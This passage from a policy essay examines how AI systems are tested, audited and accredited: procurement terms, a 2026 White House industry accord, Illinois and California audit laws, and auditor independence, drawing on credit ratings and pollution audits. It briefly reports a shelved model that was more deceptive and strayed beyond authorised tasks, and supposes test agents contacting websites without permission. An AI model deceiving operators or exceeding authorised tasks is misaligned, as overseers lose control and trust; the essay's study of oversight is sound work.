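A benefits office could therefore write its test into the contract for its rent agent. The supplier would have to provide the version that passed, give notice before changing it, hand over records of the agent's actions and allow repeat tests. The office could hold back a tenth of each month's fee until caseworkers had checked a sample of claims, and end the contract if the agent disclosed an address. A grant could not impose these conditions, and they don't need a new law or an international vote.

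The testing centre's March 2026 agreement with the GSA, the federal buying agency, is a step in this direction. It covers USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to AI models. According to the GSA, the centre will provide tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and will help test models in real federal work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

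The announcement doesn't specify a pass mark or what happens to a model that does badly. Its stated goal is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". A good test will sometimes slow adoption, so staff need to know which of these aims comes first.

The government may also have less bargaining power than its size suggests. In August 2025 the GSA arranged for agencies to get a year of chatbot access from OpenAI and Anthropic for $1 each, which leaves an agency almost no money to withhold. But companies offer such prices to win later business, so the threat of exclusion from USAi could still matter a great deal.

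Government purchasing spreads bad tests as effectively as good ones. The GOSIP rule on computer networks showed that agencies can comply with a requirement on paper while using something else for their real work. For AI, a more likely mistake is a checklist item on whether the supplier has tested for bias, which a company can satisfy with whichever benchmark makes its model look best. In July 2025 a presidential order required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, although there was no agreed way to measure neutrality. It allowed suppliers to meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as their own evaluations.

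A flawed test also costs more when many cities share it. Suppose 20 cities buy an agent that passed such a test, believing that it wrongly pays one claim in 10,000, when the true rate is one in 1,000. If each city handles 50,000 claims a year, together they will make 900 more wrong payments a year than they expect. Officials who have bought the product will also be reluctant to admit that the test was bad.

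Buyers can reduce this risk by keeping the right to change the test during the contract and by pooling the results of their monthly checks. The GSA runs the platform, so it is well placed to pool them. It could also publish which models it tested and rejected, and why, so that cities without their own testers don't buy one by mistake.

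## Who checks the developers, and who checks the checkers?

A city without its own testers has to trust someone else's finding that an AI product works, usually that of a private company paid by the developer. In other industries, such findings are more trustworthy because assessors apply a published standard and an accreditation body confirms that the assessors are competent and impartial. The leading AI companies have promised to hire assessors, but no one has yet written the standard those assessors would apply.

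### From the standard to the accreditation body

Suppose a laboratory in Lyon tests software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. A standard specifies how to calculate the share of collapsed lungs the software misses. A hospital can't judge whether the laboratory did this properly, so it checks whether the laboratory is accredited. An accreditation body, such as Cofrac in France or UKAS in Britain, sends experts every year or two to read the laboratory's records and watch its staff at work. Accreditation bodies also inspect one another, so a hospital in Ohio has some reason to accept a report from Lyon.

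Laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025, which applies to testing and calibration in any field. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, its equipment is accurate and its methods suit their purpose. It must evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, protect its staff from commercial pressure and, where possible, compare its results with those of other laboratories. Accreditation covers only a listed set of tests, so a laboratory accredited for X-ray software could not claim to be accredited for testing rent agents.

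ISO/IEC 42006 applies to firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. General rules for certifiers already bar a firm from advising clients on the management systems it certifies. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on those rules with requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs.

Neither document limits how often an AI system may fail or explains how an auditor should judge whether a developer's safeguards would stop a model from deceiving its operators. A laboratory can meet ISO/IEC 17025 while carefully running a test that measures the wrong thing, and an accredited certifier can correctly confirm that a developer follows its own procedures without testing any of its models. Both documents also let the developer choose and pay the assessor.

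Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, exploited a similar gap in the rules for medical devices. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the company's quality system, but announced its inspections in advance. The company filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory for such devices. An AI developer could similarly mislead a certifier by showing it the records of one model and selling another.

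### Auditors first, standards later

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from breaking into other people's systems.
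- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The Accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which calls it a "nonbinding accord". By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White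 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and each company will write its own standard. Suppose agents at two of the companies contact an outside website without permission during a test. One company's standard counts every such contact as a failure, and the other's counts only contacts that cause damage. The two auditors could see identical behaviour and correctly reach opposite conclusions under the standards they had to apply.

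AI audits could still be useful without a common standard. American accountants audited companies for decades before their profession began to agree on common accounting principles in the 1930s, and early AI audits could similarly show what a standard should contain. For that, auditors would have to publish their methods and findings, but under the Accord they report to the company's own board.

Auditors could also begin with work that doesn't require a full standard, such as inspecting containment and counting control incidents. If they all used the incident definition that NIST, the NSA and CISA published this autumn, their first reports would be at least partly comparable.

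Finding suitable auditors by the end of the month may be difficult. The law firm Latham & Watkins, which advises AI developers, explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The state law it was discussing gave companies almost 18 months to find an auditor, while the Accord gave them three months.

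### Is a voluntary promise enough?

Vice President Vance made clear at the launch that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned", which implies that companies have a commercial reason to keep their promises.

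Speed is a better argument for the voluntary approach. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the EU's requirements for high-risk AI will start more than three years after its AI Act entered into force. Companies can also change a voluntary control as soon as they find a fault in it. The Accord also leaves open turning its measures into law later, when legislators would know more about which ones work.

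Some signatories want more than the Accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", Basu reports. Three weeks before signing, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI's position is not purely selfless, because a large developer can afford to comply with such rules more easily than a small one. But it is some evidence that one signatory doesn't consider self-policing sufficient.

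The most specific criticism comes from people who sell audits. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the government required accredited auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another professional auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. That protection would also benefit established firms. But both auditors are right that the Accord's four layers lack these definitions.

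A more basic weakness is that a company faces no specific penalty for breaking its promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, so it might penalize a company that falsely advertised an independent audit. But hiring a weak auditor, or replacing one who found too many faults, probably wouldn't count as deception.

### OpenAI's own threshold

One company did act on a bad test result that autumn. On 28 September, the day before the Accord, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

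The decision is good evidence for the administration's view that companies can police themselves. OpenAI had a threshold, which most public tests of AI lack, and when the model missed it, the consequence was expensive. The reported fault would also matter to a benefits office.

Outsiders don't know what threshold GPT-6.1 Astra missed or by how much. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and customers can't tell whether the newer model behaved better or OpenAI changed the test. Another company could have released an equally deceptive model, since no public rule applied to either company. OpenAI could also decide differently next time, for instance if a rival were about to release a stronger model.

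An external auditor could settle some of this without a common standard. It could check whether OpenAI wrote down the threshold before running the tests, applied the same one to both models and recorded any exceptions. Customers would learn much more from a short public statement on those points than from hearing only that an audit took place.

### What the states require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California has since passed two laws on who may carry out AI audits, and Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports. California's earlier law on frontier AI and New York's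 RAISE Act require large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

| Law | Who must have an audit? | Who may do it? | What does the auditor check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A competent third party, with no financial interest between it and the developer | Compliance with the law's main safety section, including the developer's own published framework |
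| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Organisations that the state designates or registers | Controls and processes needed to comply with state law |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Not specified | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not specified | No audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | The commission is to recommend licensing rules | Undecided |

The Illinois audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One developer might set its threshold at completing 10 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network and another at completing all 32, and an auditor could find that both had complied with the law.

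The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a detailed rulebook, but no equivalent exists for the safety of frontier models. Developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so a good test-method standard could eventually become part of the audits. Until then, auditors will mostly check whether companies did what they said they would do.

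Such an audit is still useful because the auditor must have access to unredacted documents, explain its methods, assess the company's internal controls and describe any serious departure from the law. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the developer may stop the auditor from taking notes or copying material, and the state is entitled only to a redacted report. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which is less than 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

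The audits may also make companies more cautious about what they let auditors write down. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and advises developers to consider the role of legal privilege. Cooley, a law firm, sells advice on such audits, so it has reason to stress the danger. But if companies respond by asking for narrow audits with bland conclusions, the published summaries will be of little use.

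The Illinois law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It would not help the hospital with faulty X-ray software or the city with an overreaching rent agent.

California started with the auditors. SB 813 is a voluntary scheme, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney. The state must certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out covered audits. A hospital can use a register to find auditors, but a listing shows competence only if someone tests applicants before adding them.

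An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a standards and safety commission, and its definition of an audit included assessing a model against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The definition in the enacted laws, as Xinhua reports it, covers only the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed both California bills because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still being developed. Its members would have to pay for duplicate audits. California could address much of this concern by accepting audits done for Illinois or under the Accord, if the auditor met California's requirements. If California waited for the international standards instead, it could be waiting until 2030.

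### The auditor and its client

The Illinois law bars a developer from making an auditor's payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it next year. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, a harsh report could cost the auditor $10 million over the next five years, even though this year's fee is safe.

Credit ratings provide unusually clear evidence of what can happen when companies pay the agencies that assess them. Investors used to pay for ratings of companies' bonds. Moody's began charging the companies instead in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie later compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged the companies, it gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.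 A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

The consequences were much worse in the housing boom. According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Moody's also used poor statistical models, so the payments do not explain the whole failure.

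Reputation doesn't always keep auditors honest, though they can argue that theirs is worth more than any client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts and collapsed as a result. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI auditing, cites this case to show how much auditors have to lose, but that risk didn't stop Andersen. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Unlike Andersen, Moody's and Standard & Poor's survived, remaining the largest rating agencies after the financial crisis because borrowers had few alternatives. AI developers will also have few alternatives, at least at first, so a bad auditor might keep its clients.

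An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI. METR analysed the incident with a model from the same family as those that took part. Its findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the free access made the report more favourable. But a less cooperative company could have refused access, and a related model might overlook the same things as the agents it was investigating.

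### Would a clearinghouse fix this?

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, oversee their work and assign them to companies, so that developers would no longer choose their own auditors. Developers who opted in would pay fees into the system, which would also help new audit firms enter the market.

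The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on an experiment with 473 of the factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

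Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much, and repeating tests on AI models would be affordable. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests on a model and misreports 20 of them. A checker who repeated ten tests chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the misreported results. The checker would need the same version of the model and would have to allow for answers that vary between runs,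 as smoke measurements also do to some extent.

Assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for pollution. Gujarat had many auditors with similar skills, but few firms can assess a frontier model, and some of them already work for the developers. After excluding firms with conflicts of interest, the clearinghouse might have only one or two left. It could start with fixed terms of perhaps three years, during which a developer could not dismiss its auditor without the clearinghouse's consent. This would reduce the pressure on auditors to please developers, even if developers still chose their own auditors.

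Congress has also rejected a similar idea. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities. The final law replaced this with a study and left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up the board. Opponents argued that agencies would have less reason to do good work if they didn't have to compete for clients. A clearinghouse could address this by repeating some measurements, as was done in Gujarat, and giving more work to auditors whose results held up.

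The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the proposal. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, just as a company with weak products can avoid NIST's voluntary tests. The clearinghouse would work much better if federal agencies bought only from participating developers, or if Illinois accepted only auditors assigned by the clearinghouse.

The Federation defends the clearinghouse by arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so the government should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and a president who could pressure a testing agency could presumably also influence which auditor examined a favoured company. Assigning auditors at random would limit this, as would publishing the list of eligible auditors before each draw.

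### What accreditation could add

Accreditation takes longer to corrupt than a single audit, because an accreditation body deals with many firms and has less at stake in any one report. American accounting is a rough guide to how much accreditation can achieve. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board, funded mainly by fees from public companies, to register and inspect those companies' auditors. Congress also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

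In 2023 the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined had too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they are risky, and missing evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, these are high rates for an old profession with detailed standards, so even accredited AI auditors will probably make many mistakes. But without inspections, nobody outside the firms would have known about the missing evidence.

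Inspectors could do this because they had auditing standards to compare the work with. An accreditation body for AI auditors could already examine their qualifications, finances and handling of conflicts of interest, but it couldn't yet judge whether they had assessed a model's honesty correctly. This is partly why the UK government considered the market too immature for accreditation. Accreditation could begin with narrower work where assessors already have clear criteria to apply, such as checking the containment of test environments or measuring how many cases X-ray software misses.

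NIST is an obvious candidate to run such a scheme in America. Its accreditation programme already assesses laboratories that test voting machines. But a NIST centre also tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers, so the agency might have to judge an auditor whose findings contradicted its own. It would need to separate the staff who test models from those who accredit auditors, or let another body accredit auditors of frontier models.

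American car makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator then tests a sample, although the Federation writes that nobody would rely on car makers' own assessments of safety. A government evaluator could likewise repeat some of an auditor's tests through an ordinary customer's account and publish any large differences. This check would be simpler because the evaluator would not need to accredit anyone or assign auditors.
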